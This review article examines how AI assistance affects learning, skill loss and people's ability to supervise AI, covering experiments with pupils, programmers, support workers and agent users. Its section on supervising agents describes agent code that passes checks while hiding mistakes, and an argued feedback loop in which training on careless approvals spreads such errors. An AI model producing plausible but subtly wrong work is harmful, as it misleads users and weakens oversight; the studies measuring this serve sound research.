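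The evidence that feedback improved test performance is not very strong. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high with feedback, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, or no effect. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that. Even if the improvement is real, it only brought people back to roughly the level of those who had practised without AI, as GPT Tutor had done in Turkey.

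Norman wanted machines to report their own difficulties, whereas here the software gives feedback on the person using it. People who received this feedback changed what they did, but they were not significantly better at judging their own ability, as measured by their predictions of their test scores.

With the points in place, people used the assistant less, even for guidance that carried no penalty, and their test results did not improve. Penalizing some kinds of help apparently discouraged good questions as well as bad ones.

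Unlike GPT Base, the assistant alone did no significant harm in this experiment, possibly because of its default. Fewer than 40% of the people in that group asked for a complete answer, whereas most conversations with GPT Base included a request for the solution. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of an online maths platform, describes three other experiments, by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help lowered later unaided performance. According to Maier and colleagues, 61% of the participants in that work said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. But the estimate for the assistant alone is too imprecise to rule out considerable harm, so the studies may not disagree.

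### Students who learned more with AI

Using AI can also leave people better at a task once they no longer have the AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half the computer labs allowed AI. All the students could read and search the web, so the experiment compared studying with AI to ordinary study.

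Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without AI. Students from the AI labs got 63.5% right and the others 56.3%, a difference of about one correct answer for every three students. A week later, again without AI, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 percentage points and wrote somewhat better essays.

These students had ordinary ChatGPT, with no instructions to withhold anything, yet they learned more. This is partly because someone can learn facts and concepts about carbon capture from a clear explanation, whereas solving equations takes practice, which students miss when they copy answers. The students also used AI differently from the Turkish pupils, most often to explain concepts, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

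Chat records support this account. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with it and 9% as having it do the work, while most of the rest did both. The students who had AI do the work handed in better essays in the first session but had lost that advantage a week later. That 9% can only be a handful of people, and they chose for themselves how to use AI, so they may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

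A much larger trial also found a gain from general-purpose AI models given little guidance on how to tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave some students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Among 2,383 participants, those with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those without tutoring, and about as much as those with human tutors. But the students without tutoring spent the hour watching unrelated videos, so the trial shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than no study, which is consistent with the Turkish experiment. Handshake AI, part of a company that works with AI, ran the trial.

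Trials that compare AI with other kinds of study report smaller gains or none:

- In a university course on mathematical proofs, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students with earlier access to AI got better homework marks, but averaged 70 in the next exam without it, compared with 72 for the others. The difference was not significant.
- Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that AI helped students recover from mistakes in maths practice. On delayed tests, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant, and they came when students also had to get three answers right in a row.
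- *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 British pupils, set a higher bar by comparing AI with human tutors. Pupils with the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, and those with human tutors alone 60.7%.

Another way to make a tutor more useful is to change the practice problems instead of the conversation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, describes a five-month trial in Taipei, where high-school pupils learned the programming language Python. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Turkish experiment. All the pupils used the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of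 each problem based on the pupil's earlier attempts and chats.

The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices, enough to move an average pupil from 50th to about 44th in a class of 100. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but pupils in the second spent more time on them and made more attempts. Beginners gained most, and pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The Hechinger Report notes that all the pupils had volunteered, and the analysis covers only 770 of the 1,047 who enrolled. The trial had no group that learned without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

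### Brain recordings at MIT

The best-known study of AI and learning is probably *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people through sensors on the scalp while they wrote short essays. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

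The study did not show that ChatGPT damages the brain, though many news reports took it as proof of this. One would expect less brain activity during an easier task, and people using a calculator would probably show something similar. Failing to remember a sentence that a chatbot wrote is not a sign of poor memory, though it suggests that these people paid little attention to their own essays.

The fourth session bears most on lost skill, but it was also the smallest part of the study, with only 18 people returning. In it, former ChatGPT users wrote without the tool, and people who had written unaided used it for the first time. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections than people who had been writing unaided all along. But the education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone pointed out that the unaided group had practised writing that way three times, while the former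 ChatGPT users were trying it for the first time. Other critics questioned the analysis of the recordings. Comparing essays that both groups wrote without AI after equal practice would be a better measure of their skill than the recordings.

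## Programmers and call-centre staff who learn with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment similar to the one with pupils learning school maths in Turkey. Their participants were 52 programmers who already knew their trade but had to learn a new part of it while doing a job. The trial came from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude.

Trio is a library (a set of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as data from a server. All the participants wrote Python at least once a week and had more than a year's experience of it, but none had used Trio. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

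The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Half the programmers, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. Both groups had instructions and could search the web. Everyone received a flat fee of 150 dollars and was told to work as fast as possible, but knew that a quiz would follow.

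Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Little time saved and less learned

The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI helped people finish, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. But some people spent up to 11 minutes thinking up and typing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant might have saved them.

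The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, which both groups took without AI, and the other group averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by the summary. The difference is statistically significant, but with 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 7.

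The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code and narrowest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so fixing them taught people what the quiz tested. This is a problem for anyone who expects programmers to supervise AI, because finding errors is the skill they would need most.

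The programmers took the quiz minutes after the tasks, and nobody tested them again. They had no skill with Trio to lose, so the trial measured how much they learned in one sitting, not a lasting loss of skill. At worst, it shows the beginning of never-skilling. Someone who used Trio every week would have many more chances to learn it. The participants also had less reason to learn the library than an employee who would need it again soon.

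Unlike the pupils with GPT Base, the programmers who used AI seem to have noticed the problem. They rated their own learning lower than the control group did. Some wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly everyone in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

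| What people did | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 | 35% |
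| Repeatedly had AI check their code or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better, while those who left the coding or debugging to it scored far worse. Copying out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to their scores.

The programmers chose these habits for themselves, so the table doesn't show which habits to adopt. Someone who already understands how programs wait for data can ask a sharp question about Trio, and would probably have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who is lost may ask the assistant to fix one error after another, in which case confusion explains both the habit and the low score. The groups are also tiny, and the best score in the table comes from only two people. Anthropic does not claim that the habits caused the scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On*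 (2026), a paper on AI and practice, also treats the contrast between habits as only descriptive, though it treats the trial's average effect as causal.

Researchers would have to assign habits at random to find out which ones protect learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that trials have mostly randomised the interface, such as a tutor that withholds answers, rather than how people use it. It also cites a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation, a very large gain. AI can evidently teach people who still do the work, but the trial does not show how the programmers who delegated everything would have done with better habits.

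### Support staff during AI outages

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a much larger study, found that customer-support workers had apparently learned from AI and could still use what they had learned when it was unavailable. It covered 5,172 workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat.

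The company gave some workers an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best workers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

Because the company had a limited budget and only two trainers, it introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Members of the same team got it at different times, which let the researchers compare each worker's progress with that of colleagues who did not have it yet. Managers decided who went first, so this was not a randomised trial, but workers who got the assistant in the company's earlier small randomised pilot improved by a similar amount.

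With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

These figures measure people and software together, like the practice marks in Turkey. The researchers could separate the two because the assistant sometimes broke down, for a few minutes to a few hours. Chats were 10 to 15% shorter than before its introduction when it was working, and 15 to 25% shorter during large outages. Workers who had used the assistant for a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they started using it, but after three months they were clearly faster. If they had merely relied on the suggestions, they should have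 slowed down as soon as the suggestions stopped.

This result is encouraging but less certain than the 15% figure. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have had different problems on those days. It would be odd if people really saved more time without the assistant than with it. The outage results also cover only the length of chats, because the researchers could not tell whether each problem had been solved. The results are not split by experience, so the study does not show directly that new workers, who gained most while the assistant was on, kept those gains.

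The gain during outages appeared only among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start; those who often ignored them were no faster, even after months of access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that people learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. They may be right, but the workers chose how closely to follow the AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as the table of programmers' habits.

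### Why the results differ

The support workers had months to learn, compared with about half an hour for the programmers. The support workers' tasks also resembled one another. Half of all chats concerned either payroll and taxes or access to accounts, so a good question from one chat would often work in the next. Customers replied within minutes, so workers could see whether a suggestion had helped. The programmers could learn from error messages that something was wrong, but the assistant removed most of those messages.

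The support workers also kept practising. Even on normal days the software made no suggestions in 30 to 40% of chats, and when it did, a person still had to run the conversation. The programmers' assistant, by contrast, could complete both tasks. Before AI, the support workers' training was largely a short weekly talk with a manager, who might tell them to be quicker without explaining how. An assistant that showed them what the best workers wrote could easily improve on that.

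Finally, the two studies measured different things. A support worker can learn that a certain question shortens a chat without knowing why, while the programmers had to explain how Trio works. Neither study varied these conditions, so their results cannot show which mattered most.

Months of practice and feedback are probably important, because gains from short exposure tend to disappear. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people did better on writing tasks with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to the next task they did alone. In another, by Wiles and colleagues, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not after they stopped using it.

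*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a large randomised experiment in customer service on the shopping platform Alibaba, confirms part of the pattern. AI raised customer ratings most for the workers previously rated lowest and lowered them for those previously rated highest. The paper leaves long-term learning and deskilling to future research.

The decline among the best workers could eventually affect everyone who uses the AI. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, skilled workers increasingly followed the AI's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The AI learned from those chats, so later versions might have fewer good new answers to copy. The theory of technology dominance predicts this kind of stagnation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of it during their study.

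### What office workers say about their own thinking

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft asked a wider range of workers how AI affects their thinking (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). The 319 respondents used generative AI at work at least once a week and gave 936 examples of tasks, from writing code to preparing a leaflet for diabetic patients. All the results are self-reports, and nobody tested how well the respondents thought with or without AI.

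The workers said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, by which they mostly meant setting clear goals, improving their prompts and checking the answers. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported any critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%.

The survey cannot show that AI makes people think less, though many news readers would take this to mean that. People may trust the AI with a task because the task is easy, and easy tasks need little thought. For most kinds of thinking, around three quarters of the answers described less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean people thought less, or that the AI helped them do the same thinking more easily.

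Microsoft Research later stressed that people check important work more thoroughly. That is sensible, but Lee and colleagues worry, as Bainbridge did, that people who rarely exercise their judgement will be out of practice when the stakes are high, though the survey did not test this.

Forty-four people gave lack of time as a reason for not checking the AI's answers. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired. Fifty-eight said they had trouble inspecting the answers, for example because they did not know enough about the subject, which more motivation would not fix.

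### Supervising an agent

That difficulty is greater with AI agents, which carry out many steps before a person sees the result. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a hidden mistake. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

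People easily spotted the visible failures, but found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Self-rated skill in Python | Number of people | Hidden mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

These percentages measure d, the share of errors a reviewer catches. If an agent left ten hidden mistakes in every 1,000 pieces of code, beginners would let about eight through and advanced programmers about four. How often people used agents made no detectable difference. The groups are small, though, and the beginners' 17% is two mistakes caught out of twelve. The rates also depend heavily on the task. People fixed 75% of the mistakes in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

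These results support both Bainbridge and Norman. Skilled programmers caught more of the hidden mistakes, and participants in general readily noticed a mistake when a clear signal pointed it out. The signal's effect may not last. When a hidden mistake came straight after a visible failure, people caught it in 12 of 24 cases, but when a correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

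In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand what an agent has built for them. They asked 54 computer science students to make a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

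The students who used the agent finished sooner and produced better games, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. Those questions favoured people who had typed the code themselves. In a fairer test, everyone then had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group started with better code but did not do much better. Among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

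With the agent, students who knew little about web programming made games as good as those of students who knew a lot, but understood their own games less. A teacher or employer who looked only at the games could not have told the two groups apart. The students knew they understood less and still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. That preference is reasonable if nobody will ever need to change the game.

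Both experiments lasted a single session and used small tasks, whereas people now give agents much longer ones. Studies of real workplaces are mostly descriptive so far. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers improvise ways of supervising agents and change them over time, and that this supervision starts when they configure the agent and plan the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption failed in the experiment with hidden mistakes.

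These experiments cannot show that supervising agents itself reduces a person's skill, because nobody in them supervised agents for months. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does, by analogy with older kinds of automation. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they tested did, because agents require even less participation from the user. The students' poor understanding of their own code fits that prediction, but Balepur and colleagues did not test whether the students had learned less about programming in general.

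Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired users approve an agent's mistakes and developers train on those approvals, the next agent may make the same mistakes more often, and its users may be even less able to spot them. This is an argument rather than a finding, but a developer could test it by comparing agents trained on careful approvals with agents trained on careless ones.

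## Whether familiarity with technology makes people skilled users

The experiments with programmers lasted a few hours at most, so they cannot show how years of using a technology affect people. Children who have grown up with computers are a better test. In 2001 Marc Prensky, an American writer on education, called them "digital natives", because he thought they picked up the language of computers and video games as other people pick up their mother tongue. *Digital Natives* (Fraillon, 2026) says critics have long objected that the idea has little evidence behind it, but it is still common in public debate. Its appeal is understandable, since some children can fix their grandparents' phones.

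### What pupils can do with a computer

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests pupils in their eighth year of school. IEA, an association of research institutes and government agencies, ran it in 2013, 2018 and 2023. *An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports on the 2023 round, in which 132,998 pupils from 34 countries and one German state took part.

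Each pupil worked through two half-hour modules on everyday themes, such as a school trip. A module began with short tasks, most taking less than a minute, and ended with a longer one, such as making a presentation or an itinerary. The test software imitated ordinary programs, so experience with those programs should have helped.

| Level | What pupils at this level can do | Share of pupils |
|---|---|---|
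| Below 1 | Carry out only the simplest commands, under explicit instruction | 24% |
| 1 | Carry out basic operations and simple tasks, under explicit instruction | 27% |
| 2 | Gather and manage basic information, and make simple products with a standard layout | 34% |
| 3 | Find and manage information independently | 14% |
| 4 | Use judgement when searching for information and making products | 1% |

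Just over half the pupils were below Level 2, the European Commission's threshold for low achievement. The Commission wants fewer than 15% of pupils to be below it by 2030.

Pupils did well on tasks that only required them to operate the computer. Fraillon reports that 94% could open at least one of two links in a document, and 87% could download a file from a chat message. They did much worse when they had to judge what they found. Only 24% could describe even one way to check whether a website was reliable, and 4% could describe two. When they looked at a website advertising a product, 16% could name a sign that it might not be credible. Two thirds of them failed the easiest of these tasks, which was about a site that anyone could edit.

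Yet 84% of the pupils said they could judge at least moderately well whether to trust information on the internet. The test itself may explain some of this gap, since a pupil may sense that an advertisement is dubious without being able to write down why, and a bored 14-year-old may not try very hard. But the gap is large, and a pupil who cannot name any way to check a website will struggle when a false one looks convincing. Pupils in the more confident countries scored slightly better, so their confidence was not completely unfounded, but this doesn't show whether the confident pupils within each country were the capable ones.

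### More computers and lower scores

On average across the seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, the share of pupils who reached Level 2 fell by 11 percentage points, while the share who used computers at school every day rose by 39 points. None of the countries that took part in both rounds improved, according to IEA's *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* (2024). IEA puts all three rounds on the same scale and had kept some modules secret for reuse, so the decline is not simply the result of a harder test.

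These results don't show that computers made the pupils worse. Covid-19 closed schools between the last two rounds, and much else about what pupils do and whom schools enrol changes over a decade. The question about daily use covered "computers" in 2013 and the broader "information and communications technology" later, which may account for part of the 39 points. *Students' engagement with information and communications technologies*, a chapter on the 2018 round, reports a positive association between computer experience and computer literacy among pupils in that round. This doesn't show that experience causes skill either, because parents who buy computers early may also help their children more with schoolwork.

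Half the pupils were below Level 2 in 2023, so growing up with computers was not enough to make them skilled. Defenders of Prensky could still point out that ICILS tests no adults, so the pupils may be better with computers than their parents are. The decline is only between one generation of supposed digital natives and another.

Fraillon concludes that schools must teach pupils explicitly how to evaluate information. This is plausible, but his data give a reason for caution. In 30 of the 34 countries, the curriculum already explicitly included judging the reliability of sources, and in the other four it did so implicitly. Either teachers are not teaching this or the teaching isn't working, and the test results don't show which.

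### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Pupils took the 2023 test too soon after ChatGPT appeared for the results to show much about AI, and the next round is not until 2028. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with adults on one of the four parts of user sophistication, the ability to estimate one's own performance. The researchers gave 246 people in the United States 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open next to each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly with its help.

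The researchers then ran a second study with 452 people, 207 of whom worked without AI. This time they promised a small bonus for accurate estimates, in case people in the first study had not bothered to think about theirs.

| Group | Correct out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
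| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points, but they overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with it (first row) as without it (third row). The first row alone is therefore weak evidence that AI makes people overconfident. However, people with ChatGPT had less room to overestimate, because their scores were higher and nobody could claim more than 20 correct answers.

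ChatGPT also did not change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer were picked from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance.

What did change was who overestimated. Without AI, weak performers usually overrate themselves most and strong ones may underrate themselves, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues describe it with a model in which a person of skill θ gets a share Φ(θ) of the problems right but believes the share to be

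Φ((θ + b) / σ).

Here Φ turns a skill score into a proportion between 0 and 1, b is a bias shared by everyone in the group, and σ measures how little people know about their own skill. If σ is well above 1, less and more skilled people give more similar estimates than they should. The model's estimates are b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, and b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 for the first ChatGPT group.

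With these values, someone without AI who gets 16% of the problems right would expect 33%, and someone who gets 84% right would expect 76%. With ChatGPT, they would expect 29% and 92%. The Dunning-Kruger effect disappears, as Fernandes and colleagues say, but only because the strong performers now overrate themselves too. The model was also based on data with little variation in skill. In the first study, 136 of the 246 people scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher.

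### Did knowing about AI help?

People who said they understood the technical side of AI overestimated themselves slightly more than other people did. The correlations were .21 in the first study and .20 in the second. Their actual scores were no better than other people's.

This is weak evidence that knowledge of AI makes people worse judges of themselves. A correlation of .2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. More importantly, Fernandes and colleagues measured knowledge of AI with a questionnaire in which people rated themselves. Someone who exaggerates their score on a logic test may well exaggerate their technical knowledge too, and this alone could produce the correlation. The part of the questionnaire on using AI in practice, which comes closest to measuring familiarity, had no significant link with overestimation in either study, so there was no clear sign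 that familiarity made people's judgement of themselves better or worse.

A less prominent result of the first study bears more directly on familiarity, because it shows how people's opinion of ChatGPT changed with use. Before they started, people guessed on average that ChatGPT would solve 16.5 of the 20 problems by itself. After using it for all 20, they raised their guess to 17.7. It averaged 13.65, so their opinion of it became less accurate. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether this change was statistically significant, and a few extreme guesses may have affected the averages, though guesses rose among both weak and strong performers. The likely reason is that nobody told people which answers were right, so they saw 20 fluent explanations with little sign that about a third of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

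This also suggests that many people were overrating ChatGPT rather than themselves. In the first study, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. This was a reasonable way to get a good score, since ChatGPT alone did slightly better than the average person who used it, but it gave them no way to find out how good their score was.

### What experienced users of AI do differently

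Forty minutes with logic problems is not much experience. Someone who uses AI at work every day later discovers some of its mistakes and may learn where it fails. The companies that sell AI have the most data on such users, and Anthropic has published some of it. Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, so it has an interest in showing that they use it well, though some of its results are unflattering.

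Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Anthropic had Claude look for 11 behaviours that the company regards as signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal, checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning. In about 86% of the conversations, people built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. But longer conversations give people more chances to show any of the behaviours, so the difference may be a poor measure of skill. The sample also left out people who asked one question and stopped.

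When Claude made something for them, such as a document or an app, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. Anthropic suggests that people may ask fewer questions because the product looks finished, which would fit the results of its coding trial. But people may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation.

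The index does not yet compare new users with experienced ones, but Anthropic plans to do this. The best data so far for that comparison come from Claude Code, its coding agent. By default the agent had to ask the user to approve each action, but users could turn this off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. The share rises to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, and their rate of interrupting the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%.

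Experienced users may interrupt more because they have stopped approving every small step and now watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong. That would be a gain in skill and a sensible use of attention. The rise in interruptions may also be partly a change of method, with no change in how many mistakes people catch, because users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but have to interrupt once they turn approvals off. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten, and they probably set the agent harder tasks.

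In a text republished by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as trust building up gradually, but acknowledges that some users may simply be changing the default to suit themselves. It also argues that people give AI less freedom than it can handle. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

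Approving each action individually doesn't prove that users are careful either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. If 3% of the requests were bad, users could have reached that figure by catching every bad one or by refusing a few at random. Anthropic suspects habit, and says that letting the agent work without these requests did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Because the agent now works this way by default on many plans, a high rate of automatic approval will be even weaker evidence of what users have learned.

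Usage logs record what people typed and clicked, but not whether an interruption was justified, which mistakes nobody noticed, or how well the person would have done alone. To measure those, researchers have to plant errors and count how many of the errors people find. When Dissanayake and colleagues did this, frequent users of agents did not do detectably better, but the experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit of experience.

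### Whether an easy system makes people think less

AI has also become easier to use, so people may need less skill to get a good result. In *LLMs become more dangerous as they rapidly get easier to use*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan argues that this has a drawback. Early chatbots gave poor answers to vague requests, so users had to work out what they were asking for, an effort Carrigan calls the "burden of articulation". The first answer was often not quite right, and people clarified their thinking as they corrected it. Newer models can usually infer what someone wants from a careless sentence, and Carrigan fears that people will no longer stop to think about what they want.

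He has a point about some kinds of effort. Someone who has to tell a chatbot who will read a report, and what those readers already know, is doing part of the work of writing it. But much of what early users learned wasn't useful elsewhere. Carrigan quotes Ethan Mollick, a prominent writer on AI, who found that the old prompting techniques no longer help much. People who memorised them had learned the quirks of one generation of software, and lost little when those quirks disappeared.

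Carrigan offers no measurements, and Anthropic's data fit his argument poorly. When people asked Claude to make something, they explained their goals more often than usual but checked the result less, so these are apparently separate habits. People may still have thought harder about the task, but the data cannot show whether they did.

The main objection to Carrigan's argument is that difficulty shuts people out. He concedes that the burden required fluent writing and a degree of "cultural capital", meaning the education and confidence that people often get from their families, and that no product with a billion users could demand this. The ICILS results suggest who would have had trouble. Fraillon reports that pupils without a university-educated parent scored 33 points lower than the others, and that those with fewer than 26 books at home scored 48 points lower than those with more. Pupils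 who didn't speak the test language at home also tended to do worse.

A chatbot that needs a carefully worded request is no use to a tenant who writes badly and has to complain to a landlord about a broken boiler. One that can work from "boiler broke 2 weeks landlord ignoring me" can produce a decent letter. The tenant may learn nothing about writing letters, but would otherwise have sent a bad one or none at all. The loss Carrigan describes affects people who could have managed the harder tool and would have learned from it.

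Carrigan doubts that easier systems give all users the same advantage, because fluent people can still get more out of them. The evidence is mixed. AI helped the least skilled customer-support workers most, but students new to web programming who used an agent made games as good as the other students' while understanding less. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work, and wrote that it did not yet have full answers.

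Systems that are easy to use attract more people, but the new users are often those least able to spot a mistake. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write a letter, for example, may not notice that the letter cites a law from the wrong country. But a chatbot that was harder to use would not teach the tenant housing law. It would more likely drive them away, and people who give up on a tool get no practice at judging its answers.

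## What developers and the law ask of designers

People who cannot spot a chatbot's mistakes depend on its designers' choices. Some designers now work under written rules about users' reliance, including rules that AI companies have drawn up for their own models and a few duties in European Union law.

### The companies' own rules

Anthropic trains Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a document about how the model should behave. Askell and Carlsmith write there that Claude should not encourage people to rely on it if this isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

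They also treat unhelpfulness as a problem. The faults they list include lecturing people who haven't asked for it, adding too many caveats and doubting people's ability to make their own decisions. They suggest checking that a response wouldn't give a story to either of two imagined reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy assistants.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section from August 2026 called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which is relevant to whether users know where the system fails. The company also worries about paternalism. In an example from the *Model Spec* (2025), a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company,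 and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

### Two users with the same bug

Suppose two people paste in the same short function, which calculates a shop's average order value, and write that it crashes on days with no orders. One runs the shop and needs the page to work by this evening. The other mentioned earlier that they are taking a programming course.

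Under Anthropic's test, the shopkeeper should get the corrected function, perhaps with a note about another bug nearby. The student would gain more from a question, such as what the function divides by when there are no orders. If that doesn't help, Claude can give a bigger hint and eventually the answer.

Most requests come with fewer clues. A junior programmer with a deadline may want only the fix today but regret not learning from it next year, when the job is to find errors in an agent's code. Claude could ask what the programmer wants, but Askell and Carlsmith also count needless clarifying questions as a fault.

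A more serious difficulty is that people can weigh a drawback only if they know about it. AccComp's accountants would probably have endorsed their reliance on the software at any time in those seven years, and some of the programmers who learned Trio with AI did not regret relying on it until afterwards. Still, the test is better than following users' immediate wishes, and better than withholding complete answers from everyone, since some users, like the shopkeeper, don't need to be taught.

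### Study modes

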